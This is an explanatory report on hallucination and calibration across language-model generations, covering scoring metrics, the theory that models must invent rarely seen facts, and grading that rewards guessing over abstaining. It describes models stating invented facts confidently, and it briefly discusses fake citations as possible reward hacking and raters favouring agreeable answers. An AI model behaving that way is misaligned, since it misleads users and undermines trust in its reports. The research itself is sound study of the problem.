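# Hallucination and Calibration Across Successive Generations of Language Models

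## What hallucination and calibration mean, and how models are built

Language models are computer programs that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. They sometimes state false things as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. In May 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, universities and years, with none of the titles or years correct.

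Researchers call such an invention a hallucination, or sometimes a confabulation. The reply "15-06" also gave no sign that it was a guess. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Readers would then know which answers to check. Both hallucination and calibration depend heavily on how developers train a model.

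### From raw text to a reasoning model

A model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. Kalai and colleagues give the example of DEEPSEEK, which is split into D/EEP/SEE/K. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Tokens help explain some odd mistakes. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted 2 or 3 Ds in DEEPSEEK, which has only one, and the model's input contains few separate letters to count.

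Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage. An algorithm goes through an enormous body of text and, at each position, adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the token that came next more probable. The text carries no true-or-false labels, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model has only examples of fluent language to imitate. The resulting model, called a pretrained or base model, continues whatever text it is given, and may well continue a question with another question.

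Most developers keep their training recipes private, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, published the full recipe for its Olmo 3 models. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The team then trained the model on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, followed by 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, to prepare it for long inputs. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days, and the stages after them took about nine.

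Post-training is the name for the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns to predict tokens, but from example requests paired with good answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be another model trained on human preferences or an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem. From here on, the goal of training is no longer only to match the probabilities of real text, and calibration often gets worse.

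Reasoning training is reinforcement learning applied to long written-out working. DeepSeek described its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model produced 16 attempts, each with a passage of reasoning followed by an answer. An automatic rule rewarded a correct final answer and the right format, and left the content of the reasoning alone. The algorithm then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

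$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ sets how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that attempt. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so $A_i$ is about +1.73 for each correct attempt and about −0.58 for each wrong one. Over thousands of training steps, the experimental model R1-Zero wrote longer responses, with more checking and backtracking, and its accuracy on a 2024 competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek added fine-tuning on examples and, late in the process, rewards from models of human preference. R1 could also count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, because it spelled the word out first.

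The stages can branch. One Olmo 3 base model is the starting point for both Think, a reasoning version, and Instruct, a version that answers directly. The branches separate late. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop the family, notes that even Instruct is first fine-tuned on reasoning examples.

### What counts as a hallucination

Broadly, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The term covers two different failures. A model may misrepresent a document the user supplied, for instance by summarizing it with a figure it doesn't contain. Or it may have no document and misremember a fact, such as someone's birthday. Grounded tests measure the first failure by giving the model a text and checking whether its answer is faithful to it. Closed-book tests measure the second by having the model answer from memory. A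 model's score on one kind of test doesn't necessarily predict its score on the other.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter definition of hallucination. It calls a contradiction of the supplied text intrinsic and a departure from the training data extrinsic, and it treats factual error as a separate matter. This definition can differ from everyday usage. If a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and a model is asked where the document places them, the answer "Paris" is true but counts as a hallucination. If a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as host of the latest Summer Games, its answer is out of date but doesn't count as a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data.

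The distinction is useful because searching the web can correct an outdated answer but may do little for an invented one. It also makes some familiar cases harder to classify. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview repeated an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, calls that a hallucination, but by the stricter definition the system was faithful to a bad source. The distinction is also hard to apply because outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data. Bang and colleagues had to assume that most advanced models had trained on Wikipedia. Closed-book tests therefore mostly compare answers with facts about the world, regardless of what the model was trained on.

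### Scoring 100 questions

Suppose a model takes a closed-book test of 100 questions. It answers 40 correctly and 45 wrongly, and abstains on the other 15 by saying that it does not know. C, W and A stand for these three counts, and N for the total.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C / N | 40% |
| Error rate | W / N | 45% |
| Abstention rate | A / N | 15% |
| Error rate among answered questions | W / (C + W) | 53% |
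| Conditional hallucination rate | W / (W + A) | 75% |

The first three always add up to 100%. The conditional hallucination rate covers only the 60 questions the model did not answer correctly. The model gave wrong answers to 45 of these when it could have abstained. The rate measures how a model behaves at the limits of its knowledge, and is a poor guide to how much it knows.

Both W / N and W / (W + A) are called the "hallucination rate". *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses the term for wrong answers as a share of all questions, so the invented model would score 45%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses it for the conditional rate, which gives 75%. The two rates can move in opposite directions between releases. *AA-Omniscience* also has a category for partly correct answers, such as "25" where the reference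 is 24.8, which count in the denominator of the conditional rate but not in the numerator. If a grader moved 5 of the 45 wrong answers into that category, the rate would fall from 75% to 67% with no change in the model.

Long answers are scored claim by claim, because a single biography can contain 30 true claims and 4 false ones. Factual precision is the share of a text's claims that evidence supports, which in this example is 30 out of 34, or 88%.

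### Calibration and its arithmetic

Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with an old comparison to weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, about 20% of the days given a 20% chance, and so on. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is right only 30% of the time is perfectly calibrated if its stated confidence is always 30%.

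The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps with larger groups counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is one of the $M$ groups, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it, and $n$ is the total number of answers. For example, the invented model might have attached one of three confidence levels to each of the 85 questions it answered.

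| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 25 points |
| 60% | 25 | 10 | 40% | 20 points |
| 30% | 20 | 4 | 20% | 10 points |

The ECE is (40 × 0.25 + 25 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.10) / 85 = 0.20. Confidence differs from accuracy by 20 percentage points on average, and in this case it is too high in every bin.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes known weaknesses of ECE. The value depends on where the tester draws the boundaries between groups. A model can also reach an ECE of zero with confidence scores that aren't useful. If the invented model gave every answer a confidence of 47%, its overall accuracy on these 85 questions, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would not help a reader tell good answers from bad.

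Many studies therefore report other measures alongside ECE. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.259. A model that always reported 47% confidence would score 0.249, and one that reported 65%, 40% and 20% for the three groups would score 0.215. The last two both have a perfect ECE, so the Brier score captures a difference that ECE misses. AUROC measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is about 0.70 for the model in the table and 0.5 for the model with constant confidence. Lowering the table's three confidence levels to 65%, 40% and 20% would leave AUROC at about 0.70 because the order of the answers would stay the same,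 so a model can have a high AUROC and still be grossly overconfident.

### Two places to read confidence

All of these measures need a confidence figure for each answer, and there are two main ways to get one. The tester can read the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole string, which shrinks as answers get longer, so testers often take the geometric mean instead. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71. The tester can also ask the model how certain it is, and the number or phrase it gives is its stated confidence. Hedging and abstention can also indicate confidence, but they are harder to turn into numbers.

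A model's token probabilities and its stated confidence need not agree. Token probability measures how likely a piece of text is to come next, so it depends partly on wording. A model might give "Canberra" a probability of only 0.5 as the opening of its reply because "The capital is Canberra" is nearly as likely, even when no other city is a likely answer. Stated confidence is more generated text. The model produces "80%" in the same way as any other tokens, influenced by how its training examples express certainty, and nothing in the process forces the figure to equal an internal probability.

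Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, showed that comparisons between token probabilities and stated confidence depend heavily on how the probabilities are read. They took five open models and four question sets, fixed each model's answers and stated confidence, and changed only the text before the answer when reading the token probabilities. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The token score's AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702. The signal with the higher AUROC reliably changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Most of these models were small, but the shift also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters. A claim that a model is well calibrated therefore means little unless one knows which signal the tester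 read and how. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that users see only the model's words, not its token probabilities.

### What a new generation is

A new generation can mean a larger model. OpenAI historically increased training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, about 100-fold with each whole-number version of GPT, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5 broke this pattern, and Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new reasoning methods could achieve the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining.

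In that case, "generation" refers to a newer training recipe. For example, Ettinger and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning stage for longer and gave the resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think, a new version number.

Product names are an even looser guide to how models are built. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure under European Union rules, names Gemini 3 Pro as the basis of Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash and several others. By contrast, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes that model as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of an earlier one. Names also change quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists Gemini 4 Argon less than eleven months after Gemini 3 Pro, of November 2025, with Flash models numbered 3, 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 in between.

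Successive commercial releases usually differ in several of these respects at once, and in others, such as the training data's cutoff date and how readily the model abstains. If the newer release hallucinates less, the cause may be its size, its data, or a few weeks of post-training, and the developer seldom publishes enough to tell which. To isolate a cause, researchers need models that differ in only one respect, such as models of several sizes trained on the same data, or versions of one model from successive stages of training, like the intermediate versions that the Olmo team released.

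## Theory: why trained models guess

One way to separate these causes is to work out mathematically what each stage of training would do under ideal conditions. In the best-known analysis, pretraining makes a model invent some facts even if its training text contains no errors. Post-training could then teach the model to abstain, but the usual grading methods discourage abstaining.

### Facts that appear once

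In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved the first part of this argument for base models. They consider a sentence about what Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch last Tuesday. A good predictor of text should assign fairly high probability to such sentences, because people write a lot of them. But a program that makes up such a sentence will nearly always write something false.

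The proof covers arbitrary facts, such as lunches and birthdays, that can't be inferred from a rule or pattern. In the proof, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur in real text, on average, with that same frequency. Some of the true statements in future text will be missing from the training data, so a calibrated model must give unseen statements about as much probability as those missing truths have in real text. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the true unseen statements from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

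The share of future statements that the training data lack is called the missing mass. Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953: take the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. If many items have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up yet. With this estimate, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

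$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when the training set is large and each fact has a great many false alternatives.

The bound also depends on the training data containing no information about which unseen statements are more likely than others. This assumption fails for people who eat the same lunch every day, because a model can learn their habits. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up, separates two parts of the assumption. If unseen statements are equally likely to be true but may differ in how often people make them, the error term grows with the size of the training set, but this growth disappears if their expected frequencies are also equal.

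### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that receive questions and may abstain. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Their central idea is that generating valid text is at least as hard as recognizing it.

Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from $E$. The model acts as the judge, and accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of this "is it valid" quiz that the model gets wrong, and $\text{err}$ is the share of its own output that is erroneous, then

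$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration at the threshold. It is the difference between how often the model's output has a probability above the threshold, according to the model, and how often real text does.

The proof handles the two kinds of mistake on the quiz separately. Each error that the model wrongly accepts makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the quiz, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice its share of the quiz. Now suppose valid texts that the model wrongly rejects make up a share $m$ of the quiz. They make up $2m$ of real text, because valid texts fill only half the quiz. A calibrated model generates texts below the threshold as often as they occur in real text, so $2m$ of its output falls there. There are $|V|$ valid texts, and each one below the threshold has a probability of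 at most $1/|E|$, so they account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this output and the rest must be errors.

The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as the example of a single birthday shows. Suppose the training data don't contain a person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid, including the right one. It is therefore wrong on the valid half of the quiz, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. With one valid date, 364 errors and $\delta = 0$, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

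For a whole population, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, written $\text{sr}$. This is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in training, divided by the number $n$ of training examples. Their bound for arbitrary facts, which again holds with at least 99% probability, is

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln n}{\sqrt{n}} - \delta$$

where $|E|$ is now the number of wrong answers to each question. Suppose the data include 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is 20%. The second term is 2/364, about 0.5%, and the third is about 1.5%, so a perfectly calibrated base model must give a false birthday at least 18.0% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model errs no more than about 20.1% of the time here. Their rule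 of thumb, that a singleton rate of 20% means at least 20% hallucination, leaves out the small terms. These matter more with less data: with 1 million examples and the same singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum is only 7.7%. All these figures assume that users ask about people as often as the training data mention them. A test about obscure people would produce more errors.

### Why next-token training rewards calibration

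Both bounds apply in full only to a calibrated model. A pretrained model can be expected to be calibrated because of the loss that pretraining minimizes, which is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

Suppose 70% of texts with a certain opening continue with "rain" and 30% with "sun". If the model gives "rain" a probability of $q$, its average loss is $-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$. The loss is 0.76 at $q = 0.9$ and 0.69 at $q = 0.5$. It reaches its minimum of 0.61 at exactly $q = 0.7$, so too much or too little confidence raises it.

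The same holds for whole texts, because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Let $H$ be the set of texts above the threshold, $p(H)$ the share of real text in that set, and $\hat{p}(H)$ the share of the model's output in it. Now multiply the model's probability for every text in $H$ by a factor $s$, and rescale everything so that the total is still 1. The average loss changes by

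$$-p(H)\ln s + \ln\bigl(s\,\hat{p}(H) + 1 - \hat{p}(H)\bigr)$$

The slope of this expression at $s = 1$ is $\hat{p}(H) - p(H)$, and the size of that slope is $\delta$. As long as $\delta$ isn't zero, a small change in $s$ lowers the loss. Training a model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore push $\delta$ toward zero, and OpenAI's published curves for the GPT-4 base model show good calibration on multiple-choice questions.

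This is a weak form of calibration. It concerns a single threshold, whereas ECE covers the whole range of confidence. A model that gave every possible text the same probability would also have $\delta = 0$, so calibration in this sense requires very little knowledge.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training no longer has to match the probabilities of real text, so it could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that grading discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. On 3,650 questions about birthdays the model doesn't know, random guesses would earn about 10 points and produce about 3,640 false statements, while abstaining every time would earn no points and produce no false statements.

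Reinforcement learning can build this incentive to guess directly into a model. If training rewards only correct final answers, as DeepSeek's did for R1, "I don't know" gets the same zero as a wrong answer, and training discourages both equally.

Benchmarks also affect models indirectly, because developers use them to choose data, algorithms and which version to release. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade chat responses on a ten-point scale, but its instructions could still give an abstention fewer points (3 or 4) than a fair answer containing factual errors (5 or 6). Ranking models by accuracy can also be misleading. Kalai and colleagues note that on one test, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini but made far more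 errors.

### A penalty for a chosen level of confidence

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. A model whose answer has probability $q$ of being right expects to score

$$q - L(1-q)$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence target $t$, the expected score has to be zero when $q = t$. Solving $t - L(1-t) = 0$ gives

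$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

With this penalty, the expected score simplifies to $(q-t)/(1-t)$, which is positive exactly when $q$ is above $t$.

For a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, but the *Nature* version is correct.) A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should abstain. It should answer if the target is below 60%.

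| Target $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

An equivalent scheme gives partial credit of $t$ for abstaining and nothing for an error. At a target of 75%, the model would get 0.75 points for abstaining and an expected 0.6 for answering.

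Stating the penalty matters because users differ in how much caution they want. A cautious model will score best under one hidden penalty and a bolder model under another, but when the question states the penalty, a single model can adjust and do well under all of them. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioral calibration. A tester can check it by comparing a model's accuracy and error rate at several penalty levels, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

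### What the bound leaves open

The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable, despite the 2023 paper's title. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. The bound wouldn't constrain a model that always abstained, either. Questions in real text usually get answers, so such a model would have a $\delta$ close to 1, and the right-hand side of the inequality would be zero or negative.

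Such a model is badly calibrated only as a predictor of text like its training data. The confidence it states to users could still be very well calibrated. If it abstained exactly when it would have been wrong, for example, its abstentions would show users exactly what it didn't know. The theorem therefore allows a model to hallucinate rarely and still state its confidence accurately.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) does call hallucination inevitable, citing among other things a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), the proof counts any mismatch between a model's output and a computable true answer as a hallucination, and shows that no model can avoid mismatches on all inputs. By that definition, "I don't know" seems to count as a mismatch too. If so, the two results are compatible, because a model that can't answer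 everything correctly can still avoid stating falsehoods.

The link between singletons and hallucination has some experimental support. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models that predict each item from the previous one. They used 10,000 film records and varied how often facts repeated. As the share of facts seen once went from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. It stayed well below the singleton rate because miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration.

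They also made models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which moved probability toward facts the models had already learned. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without loss of accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. The experiments included fine-tuned language models, but the exact relationship varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. They support the direction of the effect much better than any particular rate for a large commercial model. (Kalai and Vempala were the paper's reviewers.)

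References to books and articles are harder for the theory to explain. Most publications appear in several places, such as catalogs, CVs and other papers' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low, and so should the minimum error rate the theorem predicts. Yet chatbots are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else, and the later work treats this as a case of a poor model. These errors are consistent with the theorem, which sets only a minimum, but singletons can't explain them.

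### Would new grading change training?

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring rules affect the case for adopting a safeguard. Four models answered the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. With the safeguard, a model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The table shows average scores without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
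|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard would have made every model look worse on an ordinary accuracy leaderboard, but it helped all four when the rule was stated. The gain in the middle column partly reflects a different procedure, because when errors carried no penalty, the safeguard picked the better of the two answers and never abstained.

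When told the scoring rule, the four models abstained more as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by refusing every question. The experiment shows which methods a new scoring rule would favor, but not how models would respond to training on it, because it involved no retraining.

He, He and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. An earlier team had put the target in the prompt and used $t/(1-t)$ as the penalty in reinforcement learning, but the model behaved the same way at every target. He and colleagues traced the failure largely to the training formula, also used by DeepSeek for R1, which divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. In the earlier example of 16 attempts, 4 of them right, the rewards are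 1 and −1 at a target of 50%, and 1 and −9 at a target of 90%. After the division, both cases give exactly the same values as with no penalty. The size of the penalty makes a difference only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

He and colleagues dropped the division and scaled down the largest penalties, which would otherwise have made training unstable. A model with 4 billion parameters then responded to the target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, its abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

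The results were much weaker on a revised version of SimpleQA, where the models knew few of the answers. For a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy on answered questions fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points, almost exactly as much as after ordinary right-or-wrong training. Its score under the penalties improved from −0.309 to −0.132, apparently because it abstained more often, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable. Changing the grading can make a model more cautious, but the model also needs a way to tell which of its answers are likely to be right.

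*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) makes the related objection that abstention can't fix errors that come from a wrong picture of the world. A model that is 95% sure of a falsehood will state it even when the confidence target is 90%. Kalai and colleagues accept that poor models and false training data also cause errors, and their grading argument only concerns cases where the model is unsure. The SimpleQA result suggests that there could be many errors where the model is confident.

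*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to both missing knowledge and bad incentives without measuring how much each contributes. Human preferences may also matter. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and changing how benchmarks are scored would not change that part of post-training. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence target, so good behavior under a stated penalty may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

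### Predictions for larger and newer models

For base models, the theory predicts that scale will help with some errors far more than others. Spelling follows patterns, so spelling mistakes should disappear as models grow. Errors caused by a model's design should also fall when the design improves. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, which dominated in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model can't use the "She" in "She lost it and was completely out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time across matching sentences about men and women. A model that uses the whole sentence doesn't have this limitation. Invented references should also become rarer if limited capacity causes them.

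For facts seen only once, however, the bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so a larger base model trained on the same data has the same minimum. More data may lower that minimum only slowly. Kalai and Vempala observe that in many large collections, the share of entities that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. The singleton rate can still fall, because it divides the count of these entities by the number of examples, not by the total number of entities. For example, if the number of distinct people grew with the square root of the data and half of them always appeared once, ten times as much data would cut the singleton rate by a factor of about three.

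After post-training, the theory no longer sets a minimum error rate, and the result depends on what developers reward. If they keep rewarding accuracy alone, newer models should answer more questions correctly and keep guessing at the rest. The error rate would then fall while the conditional hallucination rate stayed high. Web search would reduce the number of questions a model can't answer, but the scoring would still reward guessing whenever a search failed. If developers reward abstention instead, both rates could fall from one release to the next without any increase in model size. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a small model may more easily identify what it can't answer. A model with no Māori can decline any question in Māori, while one with some Māori has to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

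## Experiments across model sizes before post-training

Researchers can test the theory's predictions about size on model families whose members differ mainly in parameter count. The results seem to conflict. Larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but they also repeated more popular misconceptions and invented more answers to unanswerable questions.

### Calibration on multiple-choice questions

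Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four Anthropic base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, each pretrained on 850 billion tokens. They gave each model questions with lettered options, such as three possible answers to who was the first president of the United States, and took the probability the model assigned to each letter as its confidence in that option.

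Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It also improved when the prompt included a few questions with their answers. The largest model was well calibrated even on LogiQA, a set of logic problems that were hard for language models. Across the many tasks in the BIG Bench collection, accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated.

These results depended on the format. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out its chosen answer in full instead of giving a letter. It also got much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option. The largest model chose this option too rarely, even after seeing 20 examples. The option requires a model to judge whether any of the answers is right, rather than only compare them with each other. The largest model did better when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false, although it was overconfident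 at very high and very low probabilities.

### Predicting its own mistakes

The team also used the true-or-false format to test answers that the models wrote themselves. A model first answered a question about, for example, trivia, arithmetic or programming. The team then put the answer into a new prompt that asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true", which they called P(True).

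Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually stayed close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the same question also helped, mainly when the answers were short. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were considerably more accurate than answers overall. This difference grew with model size, even though larger models' mistakes were harder to detect. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them.

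A second measure, P(IK) (for "I know"), is a model's estimate, before it writes anything, of the probability that it will answer correctly. Models needed extra training to make this estimate, so Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict the share that were correct. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864.

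The predictions carried over to other tasks only partly. The AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.606 on a test of completing story passages. The Brier score on the story test was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that always predicting 50% would have scored. The model gave low probabilities to nearly all the passages, including many it could complete. Training on several kinds of task reduced the Brier score to 0.108.

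P(IK) responded to new information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer. But P(IK) may partly measure how hard a question is for any model. Of two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data, one had an average P(IK) of 0.463 on questions that only it answered correctly, compared with 0.408 on questions that only the other answered correctly.

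Kadavath and colleagues didn't expect models to be well calibrated on free-form answers, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) avoids this problem by grouping answers with the same meaning. With this method, base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters were calibrated on question-answering tests, and size made no significant difference. Some of the earlier improvement with size may therefore have come from larger models handling the lettered multiple-choice format better.

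### Popular misconceptions

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the probabilities of real text, whether or not the text is true. If 70% of the online answers to a question repeat a myth, a base model that gives the myth a probability of 70% is perfectly calibrated as a predictor of text. But software that always picks the model's most likely answer will give the myth every time. A smaller model may not have learned the myth at all.

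In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested whether models repeat falsehoods that some people believe, using 817 questions in 38 categories. They first wrote questions that some people would get wrong and dropped those that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Human judges scored the answers and counted "I have no comment" as true but uninformative.

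| GPT-3 parameters | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 billion | 14.2% | 22.8% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.3% | 12.6% | 68.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 19.3% | 4.3% | 76.4% |
| 175 billion | 18.2% | 2.2% | 79.6% |

The share of false answers rose with size because the larger models gave far fewer uninformative answers. The largest model still gave a slightly higher share of true and informative answers than the smallest.

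Two checks suggest that the models were imitating human misconceptions. Larger models did better when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, such as asking about the uses of mops instead of broomsticks. And in the separate GPT-Neo/J family, which was not used to choose the questions, the share of true answers fell from 43.6% for the smallest model to 26.8% for the largest. However, the question selection exaggerated the decline for the largest GPT-3 model. On the 380 untested questions, its average truth score was 0.284, compared with 0.258 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

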